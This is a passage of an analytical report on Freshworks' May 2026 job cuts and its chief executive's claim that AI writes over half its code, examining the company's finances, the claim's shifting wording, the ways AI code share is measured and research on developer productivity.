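# Freshworks' May 2026 layoffs and its claim that AI writes over half its code

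## Freshworks before the cuts: its business, earlier layoffs and falling share price

Freshworks is a business-software company based in San Mateo, California, with most of its staff in India. On 5 May 2026 it announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, 11% of its workforce. In *Freshworks to cut 11% jobs as AI reshapes software industry*, Rooprai reported for Reuters that the chief executive, Dennis Woodside, attributed the decision partly to AI. "Over half of our code is written by AI," he told Reuters. It is hard to judge how far that explains the cuts without knowing the state of the company at the time. It was growing, it had just recorded its first annual profit, it had made a larger cut eighteen months earlier, and its shares were cheap.

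### From Chennai to the Nasdaq

Girish Mathrubootham and Shan Krishnasamy founded Freshworks in Chennai in 2010 under the name Freshdesk, according to LatestLY (2022). It began with helpdesk software, which support staff use to receive, sort and answer customers' questions. By June 2017 its products had expanded beyond what the name described, and it became Freshworks. Customers subscribe to the software and use it over the internet, an arrangement known as software as a service (SaaS).

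Freshworks shares began trading on Nasdaq on 22 September 2021 and closed that day at $47.55. Mathrubootham said in interviews that the listing had made more than 500 employees crorepatis, people worth at least ten million rupees.

Freshworks' *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, reports about 4,500 full-time employees at the end of 2025. A majority worked in India, where the company has its main engineering site, in Chennai, and large teams for product design, customer support, sales and administration. Any big cut was therefore likely to fall heavily there.

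Freshworks' revenue grew 16% in 2025 to $838.8 million, from nearly 75,000 customers. The company spent $394.8 million on sales and marketing and $163.2 million on research and development that year (Freshworks, 2026). It spent well over twice as much on selling software as on building it, so a change in how engineers write code directly affects only the smaller budget. Research and development spending fell slightly from $164.6 million in 2024, even as revenue grew.

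### Two businesses growing at different speeds

Freshworks divides its products into two families. Employee Experience (EX) is software for IT and other internal support teams, mainly Freshservice. When an employee's laptop breaks, they file a request in Freshservice, and the IT department uses it to track the repair, the laptop and the software on it. Customer Experience (CX), the older line, is built around Freshdesk and is for teams that serve a company's customers.

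To compare the two, the company uses annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date, which differs from the revenue a company books over a year. Freshworks calculates ARR as the revenue it would expect under contract over the next twelve months if no customer bought more, cut back or left. For customers on monthly plans, it multiplies the latest month by twelve, so someone paying $1,000 a month counts as $12,000 of ARR even though they can leave in a few weeks. Monthly plans made up 13% of ARR at the end of 2025.

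The figures below come from the annual report and Freshworks' *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Woodside and the finance chief, Tyler Sloat, presented the first-quarter results to analysts.

| | EX | CX |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Freshservice | Freshdesk |
| Buyers | IT departments; also HR, finance, legal and facilities teams | Customer service teams; also sales and marketing teams |
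| Main rivals | ServiceNow, BMC, Ivanti, Atlassian | Salesforce, Zendesk, Intercom |
| ARR at end of first quarter of 2026 | Over $540 million | Over $395 million |
| Growth over a year | 27% | 6% |
| Growth without currency movements | 25% | 4% |
| Growth the company expected for 2026 | Mid-20s per cent | Low single digits |

Part of the gap comes from who buys each product and how. Freshworks sells EX mainly through sales staff who approach mid-sized and large organisations. These sales typically take 130 to 150 days but can bring in a lot of money. In the first quarter of 2026 Freshworks signed the two largest contracts in its history, both for EX. One was with a nutrition company that had spent ten years with a competitor. CX customers mostly find Freshworks on their own, through a web search or a recommendation, and start with a 14-day free trial.

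EX also had more to sell to its existing customers. Freshworks had extended Freshservice to departments outside IT and had bought two companies to go with it: Device42, which catalogues a firm's computers and software, for about $238 million in 2024, and FireHydrant, which helps engineers deal with outages, in January 2026. Some small part of the 27% presumably came with FireHydrant. Existing EX customers, taken together, were paying 11% more than a year earlier. The figure for the whole company was 6%, so CX's must have been lower.

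The slow growth of CX was also partly a choice. Woodside told the analysts that Freshworks was seeking CX customers who were more profitable to win and serve, and that it would run the business for cash to reinvest in EX. It was also moving CX customers to a new version, Freshdesk Omni, and had so far moved over 80% of them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the 6% growth rate reflected restraint and how much reflected weak demand, and managers have an interest in presenting slow growth as discipline. Either way, the company had a reason to move people and money out of CX that was unrelated to AI writing its code.

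### Two measures of profit

Freshworks reports its profits in two ways, and for 2025 they give very different impressions.

In 2025 Freshworks made its first annual profit under US accounting rules (GAAP), which count pay in shares as a cost. Its net income was $183.7 million, after a loss of $95.4 million in 2024. Only $13.2 million of the 2025 profit came from operating its software business. A tax benefit contributed $130.4 million, and interest and other income added $40.1 million.

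Freshworks' operating margin in 2025, meaning operating profit as a share of revenue, was 1.6% under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Its non-GAAP margin, which leaves out pay in shares, restructuring charges and some other costs, was 21.2%. Like other companies that make such adjustments, Freshworks argues that the excluded items obscure how the business is running.

Freshworks excludes restructuring charges, the one-time costs of a reorganisation, from its non-GAAP margin. In this case, the charge is mostly severance pay. Dismissing people therefore doesn't reduce the non-GAAP margin, but the lower salary bill afterwards raises it.

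### The earlier layoffs

Freshworks' first layoffs large enough to draw press attention came in December 2022. Business Insider India, in *Indian SaaS firm Freshworks lays off 90 employees* (2022), quoted an email in which Mathrubootham, then chief executive, told staff that about 90 of 5,200 people were losing their jobs. He called it "a structural change" and denied that it was a company-wide layoff.

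More departures followed in March 2023. A spokesperson quoted in Inc42's *Freshworks Trims Workforce For The Second Time In 3 Months* confirmed only that a "small number of individuals" were leaving as the company removed duplicated work. Media reports put the number of jobs cut at 114 to 125, which the company never confirmed. A third round in June affected senior product, engineering and sales staff in the United States. According to unnamed sources cited in Inc42's *Freshworks Undertakes Third Round Of Layoffs Within Six Months*, the company had pointed to performance reviews. Freshworks again said there had been no organisation-wide layoffs.

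On 5 November 2024, Freshworks' board committed the company to a restructuring plan affecting about 660 employees, or 13% of the workforce, according to its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to regulators. The company expected a charge of $11 million to $13 million but eventually booked closer to $10 million, or about $15,000 per affected employee.

Woodside had by then been chief executive for five months. In a message to staff, which Freshworks published as *A difficult decision to realign to our priorities* (2024), he said the board had asked him to review the strategy and that the review had produced three priorities: EX, AI and CX. Freshworks had begun merging the support, sales and marketing teams for its CX products and moving people and investment to EX. He wanted the company to become simpler and more efficient to run.

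In that message, Woodside mentioned AI as something Freshworks was building and selling. He did not suggest that it was doing the work of the people who were leaving. Entrepreneur India's *Freshworks Lays Off 500 Employees Amid AI-Led Restructuring Push* (2026) later described the 2024 cut as part of an efficiency drive "linked to AI-led transformation", applying the language of 2026 to the earlier cut. Woodside also told staff that the business was profitable, which was true only on a non-GAAP basis. In the quarter he had just reported, Freshworks had a non-GAAP operating profit of $24.0 million and a GAAP operating loss of $38.9 million.

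Freshworks gave much of the same reasoning for its 2024 layoffs, before anyone at the company cited AI-written code as a ground for cutting staff. It wanted fewer overlapping teams and more money for EX. The company's percentages imply a workforce of roughly 5,100 before the 2024 cut and 4,400 after it. Freshworks had 4,500 employees at the end of 2025, so its staff had hardly grown over a full year in which revenue rose 16%.

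Press reports disagree about how to count the May 2026 layoffs. Entrepreneur India called them the second major round in less than two years. Outlook Business, in *Freshworks To Cut 500 Jobs Globally in Fresh Restructuring Push* (2026), called them the third major round in recent years, apparently counting the 2023 cuts as one round. HRKatha, in *Freshworks cuts 11% workforce as AI expands role across operations* (2026), called them the second round that year.

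The company's documents support Entrepreneur India's account. In its 2025 results, Freshworks attributed its restructuring charges to a single plan, begun in November 2024, and recorded no such charge in the fourth quarter. On the May call, Sloat mentioned one restructuring in 2026, the one announced that day. HRKatha also put the number of jobs at nearly 660, which is the 2024 figure, so its count probably confuses the two events. The May 2026 restructuring was the second across the whole company, and the fifth time since late 2022 that the press reported job cuts at Freshworks.

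### Why investors marked software companies down

Freshworks' shares had lost most of their value long before investors began to worry about AI replacing software. On 16 March 2023 they closed at $14.17, about 70% below their first-day close. Inc42 linked the weakness in that period to inflation and lower customer spending on SaaS. In mid-2025 the shares still traded near $15.

*US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the fall of early 2026 to another cause, a new tool for legal work from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Investors took the tool as a sign that AI developers meant to sell directly to software companies' customers. Singh and Ahmed, writing for Reuters on 5 February, reported that the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in market value since 28 January. On 5 February alone, ServiceNow, which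 competes with Freshworks in EX, fell 7.6%, and Salesforce, which competes with it in CX, fell 4.7%. By the middle of the month, Fortune (2026) was citing a J.P. Morgan estimate that software companies as a whole had lost about $2 trillion in market value.

Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, attributed the selling to two fears. One was that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code would let businesses build their own replacements for software they rented. The other was that AI would let businesses employ fewer people and therefore need fewer subscriptions, since many SaaS companies charge for each user.

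Freshworks was exposed to both. Much of its growth depends on customers adding users, or "seats", and on the May call a Morgan Stanley analyst raised the debate over shrinking workforces at customers. Woodside answered that Freshworks had seen no erosion of seats. He argued that a company taking business from bigger rivals could gain seats whatever the overall market did, and he pointed to newer products for which customers pay by use. Those products were still small. Freddy AI, the company's set of AI products, had passed $25 million of ARR by the end of 2025, against more than $935 million for the whole company a quarter later. Freshworks' own layoffs also make his position somewhat awkward, because a customer that likewise found it could use AI to manage with 11% fewer people would have fewer users to pay for.

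By 5 May Freshworks' shares had fallen about 26% since the start of the year. The software index fell slightly more between late January and its April low. The periods do not match exactly, but the similar falls suggest that investors were mostly marking down the whole sector, including Freshworks. Investors soon changed their minds, and by early October the index was at its highest since November 2025. Analysts were calling the fears overblown, though Sunil also cited Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, who said the real test could come in the second half of 2027.

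### The share buyback

In February 2026, while software shares were falling, the board authorised Freshworks to buy back up to $400 million of its own stock. The board had approved a separate programme of the same size on 5 November 2024, the day it committed to the 13% staff cut.

The $400 million buyback authorisation is a maximum, and Freshworks does not have to buy any shares under it. In the first quarter of 2026 the company spent $45.4 million on 5.7 million shares, or just under $8 each, about a sixth of the closing price on its first day of trading. At that price, $400 million would buy about 50 million shares, more than a sixth of those outstanding in February. Spending it all would use nearly half of the $843.7 million in cash and investments that Freshworks held at the end of 2025.

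The buyback programme fits the way management had come to measure its success. Woodside told analysts in May that the long-term focus was on adjusted free cash flow per share, which is the cash the business generates after investing in equipment and software, with severance costs added back, divided by the number of shares. Buybacks raise that figure by reducing the number of shares, and the money spent on them is not deducted from the cash flow.

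## What Freshworks announced on 5 May 2026

Freshworks announced the job cuts on Tuesday 5 May, the day of its first-quarter results. It had told investors on 8 April that the results would come out after the US stock market closed that day (Freshworks, 2026). Woodside sent staff a memo, which the company posted on its blog, and Freshworks filed a Form 8-K with US regulators. Woodside and Sloat discussed the cuts on the results call, and Woodside also gave an interview to Reuters. The four accounts match on the size and cost of the cuts. Freshworks did not publish a breakdown by function or country, so it is hard to know how many of the people who left wrote code.

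### How staff found out

Woodside told staff about the 500 job cuts in the memo that Freshworks published as *A difficult decision to realign for our next chapter* (2026). He said every employee in North America and India would get an email within 30 minutes, in the name of a senior manager, saying whether they still had a job. Employees in other countries would hear over the following days because local rules on dismissal differ. Woodside said he would take questions at an all-staff meeting on Thursday 7 May.

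Freshworks probably announced the layoffs after the US market closed, when it was past 1:30 a.m. on 6 May in India. The published memo has no time on it, but Sloat told analysts that the announcement had come earlier that day, and their call began at 2 p.m. in California, or 2:30 a.m. in Chennai. Freshworks shares rose during the day's trading and fell only afterwards. If this timing is right, many employees in India would have found the email when they woke up.

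Woodside listed what the company was offering people who lost their jobs:

- severance pay based on length of service
- their bonus for the first quarter
- for US employees, extended health coverage and payment of COBRA premiums (COBRA is the US law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan, normally at their own expense)
- longer access to the company's counselling programme, run by Spring Health
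- careers advice and help finding another job

On the call, Sloat estimated the one-time charge at about $8 million, nearly all of it in the second quarter. The Form 8-K gave a range of $7 million to $9 million, mostly for severance. Freshworks expected to finish the layoffs by 30 June.

Sloat's estimate works out at about $16,000 per person. Freshworks eventually recorded $7.0 million for the quarter, according to its second-quarter results release, *Beats revenue and profitability expectations, raises full year estimates* (2026). That is about $14,000 per person, close to the figure for the 2024 layoffs. An average this low could mean that many of those laid off worked in India, where salaries are lower, or that many were recent hires.

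### Who lost their jobs

On the call, David Hynes of Canaccord Genuity asked Woodside why Freshworks was restructuring now and where it would find most of the savings. Woodside gave three reasons, related to sales, product development and automation across the business, but did not say how many people were leaving any of those areas. In its August results, Freshworks reported the restructuring charge as a single sum, without a breakdown by area.

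The clearest clue in the memo concerns sales, marketing and related support jobs. In March, Freshworks had put its sales and support teams, and the staff who look after existing customers, under one leader. On 5 May it also launched a separate team to market, sell and support CX products, while its field sales staff, who deal directly with larger customers, were to concentrate on EX. Woodside wrote that these changes created overlap, a word he did not use about any other part of the company.

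Woodside was vaguer about engineering. Product and engineering teams would have a "flatter structure", with leaders closer to their teams and staff gathered around common hubs. This suggests that some managers were leaving, but it is unclear whether many programmers were. He cited AI-written code in the same paragraph but didn't say how many engineering jobs it had made unnecessary. Elsewhere, Freshworks was removing layers of management and centralising functions, which could affect almost anyone in finance, HR or administration.

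Where the job cuts fell is just as uncertain. Freshworks based the new CX team in India, and by 1 July it had brought the CX sales, product and engineering teams together there, according to Freshworks' *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2026). CX staff in other countries were therefore clearly at risk. But most of the staff were already in India, so the cuts could still have fallen mainly there.

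Press reports did not break the cuts down by country. The company told Rooprai that the restructuring would affect departments globally, and Entrepreneur India reported cuts across global teams. Outlook Business expected them to affect both India and the United States. It also put the workforce at more than 5,000, which would make 500 jobs less than 10% of staff, not the 11% the company gave. The company's figure is consistent with the 4,500 employees in its annual report.

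The WARN Act and similar state laws often require US employers to notify state governments before large layoffs. These notices can show how many jobs an employer is cutting at a particular location. Layoffcheck's *Freshworks Layoffs*, a page on a website that tracks job cuts, draws on such notices and press reports, but its source for the May cut is Reuters. It gives the location as the San Francisco Bay Area, where Freshworks has its headquarters, but the 500 people did not necessarily all work there.

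The missing breakdown by job function makes it hard to judge AI's role in the layoffs. AI-written code can have had little direct effect if nearly all of the 500 employees worked in sales, marketing and support, but it could have been a major cause if 200 of them were engineers. The documents Freshworks published on 5 May are compatible with either case.

### The results published the same day

Before asking his question, Hynes had listed the good news he had just heard, including the largest deals ever and a "fantastic" sales pipeline. His puzzlement was reasonable, since first-quarter revenue had risen 16% to $228.6 million, or 14% without currency movements. Analysts had expected about $223 million.

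Both record contracts came from customers leaving Freshworks' largest competitor. The second was with Piedmont Healthcare, which Woodside said had chosen Freshservice for its lower cost, quicker installation and features for large organisations. The quarter also included the company's first EX contract worth at least $1 million a year. Outlook Business reported that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year had risen 29% from a year earlier to 1,648. Sloat said these customers accounted for about 39% of ARR.

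Freshworks was spending heavily to get this growth. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year figures that Freshworks published in August gives the costs for the first:

| $ million | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 228.6 | 196.3 | +16% |
| Sales and marketing | 112.3 | 89.2 | +26% |
| Research and development | 49.3 | 40.0 | +23% |
| General and administrative | 40.4 | 47.2 | −14% |
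| GAAP operating loss | 8.1 | 10.4 | |
| GAAP net loss | 4.8 | 1.3 | |

Sales and marketing costs and research and development costs both grew much faster than revenue, partly because Freshworks bought FireHydrant. Sloat also said the company had built up its field sales team over a year, first appointing leaders and then hiring the people under them. So Freshworks was adding expensive sales staff for EX shortly before it cut jobs elsewhere.

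Savings from AI-written code should appear most directly in research and development spending. That spending fell slightly in 2025 but grew quickly in the quarter before the layoffs. AI had not yet made the department cheaper to run, though the engineers may have been producing more software for the money.

Woodside and Sloat emphasised the non-GAAP operating margin, which was 18%, nearly three percentage points above the company's forecast. They did not dwell on its fall from a year earlier. The margin for the first quarter of 2025 was about 21% after adding back only share-based pay and restructuring charges. Freshworks' own measure also excludes a few other costs, which would make that figure higher.

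The GAAP operating loss shrank only because stock-based compensation fell by $7.7 million. The net loss grew because interest and other income dropped from $13.0 million to $1.4 million. Constellation Research's *Freshworks starts landing bigger deals in Q1* (2026) put the net loss at 2 cents a share.

Sources disagree about whether adjusted profit of 11 cents a share fell short of analysts' estimates. Rooprai reported that analysts had expected 12 cents, while Constellation Research gave their estimate as 11. MarketBeat's automatically written *Freshworks (NASDAQ:FRSH) Shares Gap Down* (2026) also gave 11, and compared the result with 18 cents a year earlier. That comparison exaggerates the decline in the business, because Freshworks began applying a standard 24% tax rate to its adjusted profit in January 2026 and also earned less interest income.

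Freshworks appears from these numbers to have had an ordinary financial reason for cutting jobs. Revenue was growing well, but its two largest operating budgets were growing faster, and management had promised investors rising profits.

### What the company forecast

Freshworks raised its profit forecast when it announced the cuts. Sloat now expected a non-GAAP operating profit of $207 million to $215 million for 2026, which Woodside described as an increase of "something like $26 million". Nearly $7 million of that came from a first-quarter margin that beat the forecast, and the rest depended on the remaining three quarters. Sloat said the new forecast included the effect of the job cuts but did not say how large it was.

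Sloat expected an operating profit of $41 million to $43 million in the second quarter, about the same as in the first. To reach the middle of its full-year range, Freshworks would then need about $64 million in each of the last two quarters, roughly $22 million more per quarter than in the first half.

Higher sales would supply some of this. The revenue forecast implied about $16 million more per quarter in the second half than in the second quarter. Freshworks keeps about 86% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing its software, so the extra revenue would add around $14 million to profit. The other $8 million or so would have to come from lower operating costs. Job cuts completed by the end of June are an obvious source, though some of the fall could come from seasonal costs, such as those of Refresh, the customer event Freshworks held in May.

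Woodside told Rooprai that Freshworks would reinvest the savings in employee experience (EX). If the rough estimate is right, though, the company expected to keep some of the savings as profit, at least in 2026. Sloat also forecast that adjusted free cash flow per share, management's main measure of success, would rise 24% to $0.94 for the year.

### How investors reacted

Freshworks shares closed at $9.19 on 5 May, up 2.3% on the day. Outlook Business reported that they rose nearly 2% after the earnings announcement, but the market had closed before the results came out. Layoffcheck lists the gain beside the layoffs, which could suggest that investors welcomed them.

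Freshworks' shares fell 2.5%, to $8.94, immediately after the results (StockStory, 2026). By the time Rooprai reported on the announcement, they were down more than 8% in after-hours trading. Few people trade after hours, so a small number of orders can move prices a long way.

The shares opened at $7.61 on 6 May, 17% below the previous close and the lowest price of the day, according to prices listed by Stock Alarm. They closed that day at $8.89, down 3.3%, and almost twice as many shares traded as the day before. On 7 May they closed at $9.03. They slipped to $8.20 the following week but were back above $9 by 18 May.

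The effect of the layoffs on the share price can't be separated from that of the results. StockStory was impressed by the profit forecast but thought growth in the number of large contracts had stalled. MarketBeat considered the job cuts bad news in the short term that might improve profits later. A 3.3% fall is small for a company reporting results, and by the close on 6 May investors had evidently decided that the announcement changed little.

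Investors had responded very differently to the larger cut of November 2024. Layoffcheck records a 28.5% rise in the share price on 7 November that year, although Freshworks had also just reported revenue growth of more than 21% and announced its first $400 million buyback.

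## What "over half of our code" can mean

Woodside made his statement about AI and code in three places on 5 May, wording it differently each time. The strongest version reached the most readers.

### Three wordings in one day

Woodside told Rooprai that over half of Freshworks' code "is written by AI". He told analysts on the results call that over half "is originated in AI today", according to Freshworks' transcript. In the memo Freshworks published, he wrote that over half of all code was "AI-generated or AI-assisted during the development and testing processes".

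"Written by AI" suggests that a tool produced the code and a person at most checked it. "Originated in AI" is looser, since an engineer may have rewritten much of what the tool produced. The memo's wording is the broadest because it includes AI-assisted code, which a person wrote with help from a tool. AI-assisted code includes a function that an engineer types out while the tool finishes two of the lines. It arguably also includes a fix that an engineer writes by hand after asking a chatbot why a program crashes.

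The memo's claim can therefore be true even if the claim Reuters quoted is false. Suppose AI tools generated 20% of a company's code and engineers wrote another 35% with AI help. The share would be 55% under the memo's wording and 20% under the Reuters wording. The Reuters claim can't be true if the memo's is false, because any code that AI wrote also counts under the memo's wording.

The mention of testing means the total could also include tests, which are small programs that check whether the product does what it should. AI tools can produce tests in bulk, and customers never run them. Freshworks has not explained whether the total includes prototypes, which teams often throw away. Its *Building with AI* describes getting from a written list of requirements to a working prototype in days instead of weeks.

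Woodside didn't give an exact percentage, a time period or a unit of measurement in any of the three places. He almost certainly meant new code, because "our code" taken literally would cover everything Freshworks has built since 2010, most of it from before these tools existed.

The memo is probably the safest guide, since people tend to draft a written statement to 4,500 employees more carefully than an interview answer. The stronger wording may still be true, as at least one other software company reported in the same period that AI generated more than half of its new code. But the memo commits Freshworks only to the wider claim, and the headline figure may include a good deal of code that people wrote.

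### What Freshworks has disclosed about its method

The most detailed account of how Freshworks measures AI code is an undated marketing case study, *Freshworks Proved AI Impact at Scale. 1,500 Engineers. One Source of Truth*, by Hivel, a Freshworks supplier that sells software for tracking engineering teams. It quotes Freshworks' chief technology officer, Murali Swaminathan, and describes engineers coding with GitHub Copilot and Cursor while other AI tools reviewed their code.

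Swaminathan said that the number of suggestions engineers accept in Cursor doesn't "tell the full story of AI adoption", and that Freshworks was measuring "AI-authored code versus manually written code". Hivel measures this by pull request, a set of changes an engineer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the product. This would be fairly strict, because it covers code that shipped. But the case study gives no AI share for Freshworks and does not explain how Hivel tells the two kinds of code apart. Woodside did not say whether his figure came from Hivel.

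Freshworks had published different measures a year earlier. In *Meet the AI-augmented engineers at Freshworks*, a post on the company's blog, Prasad (2025) reported that its engineering teams had cut coding time by 30% and improved code quality by 61%, but did not define code quality. The company had begun with a pilot of 15 engineers, then formed groups by speciality, such as mobile development and testing, so that people with similar problems could discuss them. One team had expected a project to take 70 hours and finished it in eight.

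The managers in that post insisted that AI would not take engineers' jobs. "AI tools weren't about replacing developers," said Jeykar Watson, a vice-president of engineering. Fourteen months later Woodside told analysts, without giving a number, that AI was changing "the amount of people that we need to build products".

By August 2026 the measure had changed again. In Freshworks' *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2026), an analyst asked how much the company's own use of AI was contributing to its efficiency. Woodside answered that cycle times, the time from starting a piece of work to releasing it, were about 30% shorter. He said the company was releasing software roughly every two weeks, which it had not done before, particularly for its AI products. AI had also automated much of the testing, and designers could turn a design into code that met the company's rules and send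 it on directly.

Freshworks reported coding time in 2025, a code share in May 2026 and cycle time in August 2026. Each figure sounds good, but they measure different things, so nobody outside the company can build a trend from them. Designers' use of AI tools also makes the code share harder to interpret. If a designer presses a button and a tool produces 300 lines, AI has generated code, but an engineer might not have written those lines by hand without the tool.

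### How the same week can give three shares

Companies count AI code in roughly three ways. Some count the code engineers accept from an AI tool as they work. Others count the lines that are merged into the finished product. The loosest method is to count every change in which an AI tool played some part.

In a hypothetical week, a small team's engineers accept 900 lines of AI suggestions and type 600 lines themselves. Before submitting the work, they delete 500 of the AI lines because the suggestions were wrong or they found a simpler way. They keep everything they typed, so they merge 1,000 lines, of which 400 came from AI. The merged code is spread across 20 pull requests, and the AI tool contributed to 16 of them.

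| What the company counts | Calculation | AI code share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines accepted from the tool, out of all lines entered | 900 ÷ 1,500 | 60% |
| AI lines merged, out of all lines merged | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
| Pull requests an AI tool touched, out of all pull requests | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |

The team could truthfully report either that AI was involved in over half of its code or that people wrote most of the code it shipped. A chief executive who wants to impress investors has a reason to prefer the 80% figure.

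Google published two very different figures for AI's share of its code within five months. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk's *AI in software engineering at Google* put the share at 50%. This was the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed. It excluded anything they copied and pasted. That October the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Engineers' use of AI had not halved in between, so the two figures must have measured different things.

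Another weakness of line counts is that AI tools can be wordy. If a tool takes 100 lines to do what an engineer would do in 60, AI's share of the code rises but the customer gets nothing extra.

A few heavy users can also push up AI's share of the total. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the median Cursor user generated about 700 lines a week with the tool, while a user at the 90th percentile generated close to 9,000, according to data from Cursor's maker. In a team of nine median users and one at the 90th percentile, AI would generate about 60% of the lines if each engineer also typed 1,000 lines a week by hand. Yet nine of the ten would still type most of their own code, and laying off half the team would make little sense.

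### What other companies report

Large technology companies report higher figures than they did two years ago, but they still give little detail about what they count. In April 2026 Pichai said that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". That definition is narrower than the one in Freshworks' memo in one respect, since it leaves out code that people wrote with AI help. It also specifies that engineers approved the code.

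Microsoft's best-known figure dates from April 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. He was speaking off the cuff and said the share was much higher in some projects. Repositories hold old code as well as new, so his figure might not be comparable with Google's, even for the same month.

Anthropic told Fortune in January 2026 that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across the company. An AI laboratory is likely to report one of the highest shares, because its engineers get new models early and know them well, and because the company profits when people believe its models can write software.

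Ashby, which makes recruitment software, is closer to Freshworks' line of business. Howe (2026) reported in *AI, Ashby Engineering, and the Future* that AI had generated more than half of the new code reaching the company's live systems since August 2025. He took the figure from Cursor's own statistics. Ashby therefore passed the halfway mark about nine months before Woodside's statement, and its definition seems stricter than the memo's.

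Howe, who runs Ashby's engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, drew a different conclusion about staff. He argued that the cost of producing code was heading towards zero and that AI would take over the mechanical parts of an engineer's job, so judgement and an understanding of customers would matter more. He was writing partly to recruit engineers, which gave him a reason to be reassuring. Still, two companies that sell business software reported a similar share of AI-written code within a month of each other, and only one presented it as a reason to employ fewer people.

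Surveys across many companies give lower numbers. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged in the first quarter of 2026. LeadDev (2026), a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 400 engineers and found that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. Start-ups relied on it more than large companies.

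On these numbers, Freshworks was well ahead of most software companies, using a more generous definition of AI-written code, or both. A company whose engineers would have answered 30% to DX's question could easily pass 50% if it also counted everything they had written with some AI help.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

The share of code written by AI measures how much a tool produced, but the tool also has to save time to affect the number of jobs. Woodside drew a similar distinction about his own products at the Refresh event in May. In SiliconANGLE's *Freshworks seizes AI opportunity in service operations* (2026), he argued that once AI can answer every request instantly, response speed is no longer a useful measure, and a company should ask whether the answer made the employee more productive. The same test makes sense for engineers, and researchers have tried to apply it.

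The largest experiments used early tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The trials covered 4,867 developers and gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested how to finish the code someone was typing. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, measured mostly by pull requests. Less experienced developers gained the most. The estimate is imprecise, but random assignment makes it much better evidence than comparing keen users with everyone else.

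METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result with a smaller group. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

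That slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

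METR warned that these figures probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some developers also used several AI agents at once, which are tools that carry out a whole job, such as finding and fixing a fault, rather than suggesting the next few lines. Running them in parallel made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

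Agents spread quickly while the follow-up was running. A survey by the consultancy BCG (2025) found that use of Cursor had risen from 1% to 22% since January 2025. Use of Claude Code, which Anthropic had released only in mid-2025, had also reached 22%. About half of the users of such tools reported productivity gains above 20%.

These are people's own impressions, and the METR trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. The same caution applies to the 70-hour project in Prasad's post. The team presumably did spend eight hours on it, but the 70 hours was only an estimate, and a company is likely to publicise its most dramatic example. His account of Aarthi Kathirvel, a 26-year-old engineer, is more ordinary and perhaps more useful. She needed to use a design framework that was new to her, so she described the page she wanted and Copilot produced the code. The job took one day instead of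 the three she expected. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that less experienced developers gain more.

Hivel reports larger gains for Freshworks as a whole. Swaminathan said throughput, the amount of work the engineers completed, rose by 40% in a year. Some business units released 20% to 25% more new features. Cycle time improved by at least 10%.

The 40% rise in throughput may overstate how much more software Freshworks produced, because Hivel does not define throughput. If it means the number of pull requests, splitting one large change into two would raise it without producing any more software. Freshworks was deliberately making its pull requests smaller over this period, and about 55% of them ended up with fewer than 50 lines. The number of features, which is closer to what customers notice, rose by about half as much, and only in some of the units. There was also no comparison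 group, so better management may explain part of the gains. Hivel attributes some of them to its own dashboards.

### Review time and defects

Some of the time engineers save on writing code goes into checking it. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report*, based on more than 1,100 developers, describes a "verification bottleneck" in which tools produce more code than before, but people still have to confirm that it works, and the large productivity gains many expected have not followed directly. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

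Faros AI, another company that measures engineering work, reached a similar conclusion from records of what developers did. Its *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) compared teams with high and low AI use among more than 10,000 developers. Developers on the high-use teams merged 98% more pull requests, but reviewing each one took 91% longer, and bugs per developer rose by 9%. Teams that adopt AI eagerly may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that AI caused the delays. But it shows how a company could nearly double its pull requests without producing close to twice as much finished software.

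Freshworks seems to have avoided the worst of this. Its code review time fell by 8% to 10%, according to Hivel, and time spent on rework and maintenance fell by up to 50%. The shorter reviews make sense given the smaller pull requests, because a colleague can read 40 lines more quickly and carefully than 400. "Up to" presumably means that 50% was the best team's result.

Ashby's experience is also encouraging. Howe published a graph of customer issues alongside AI's share of the code, and described the issues as broadly stable even as the number of customers grew. He had seen no decline in code quality or the team's speed. But a count of customer issues won't reveal problems that appear slowly, such as code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

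### Why half the code is not half the engineers

A simple calculation shows how far a code share can go towards explaining job cuts. The share of engineers' working time that AI frees is:

time freed = c × s × (1 − k)

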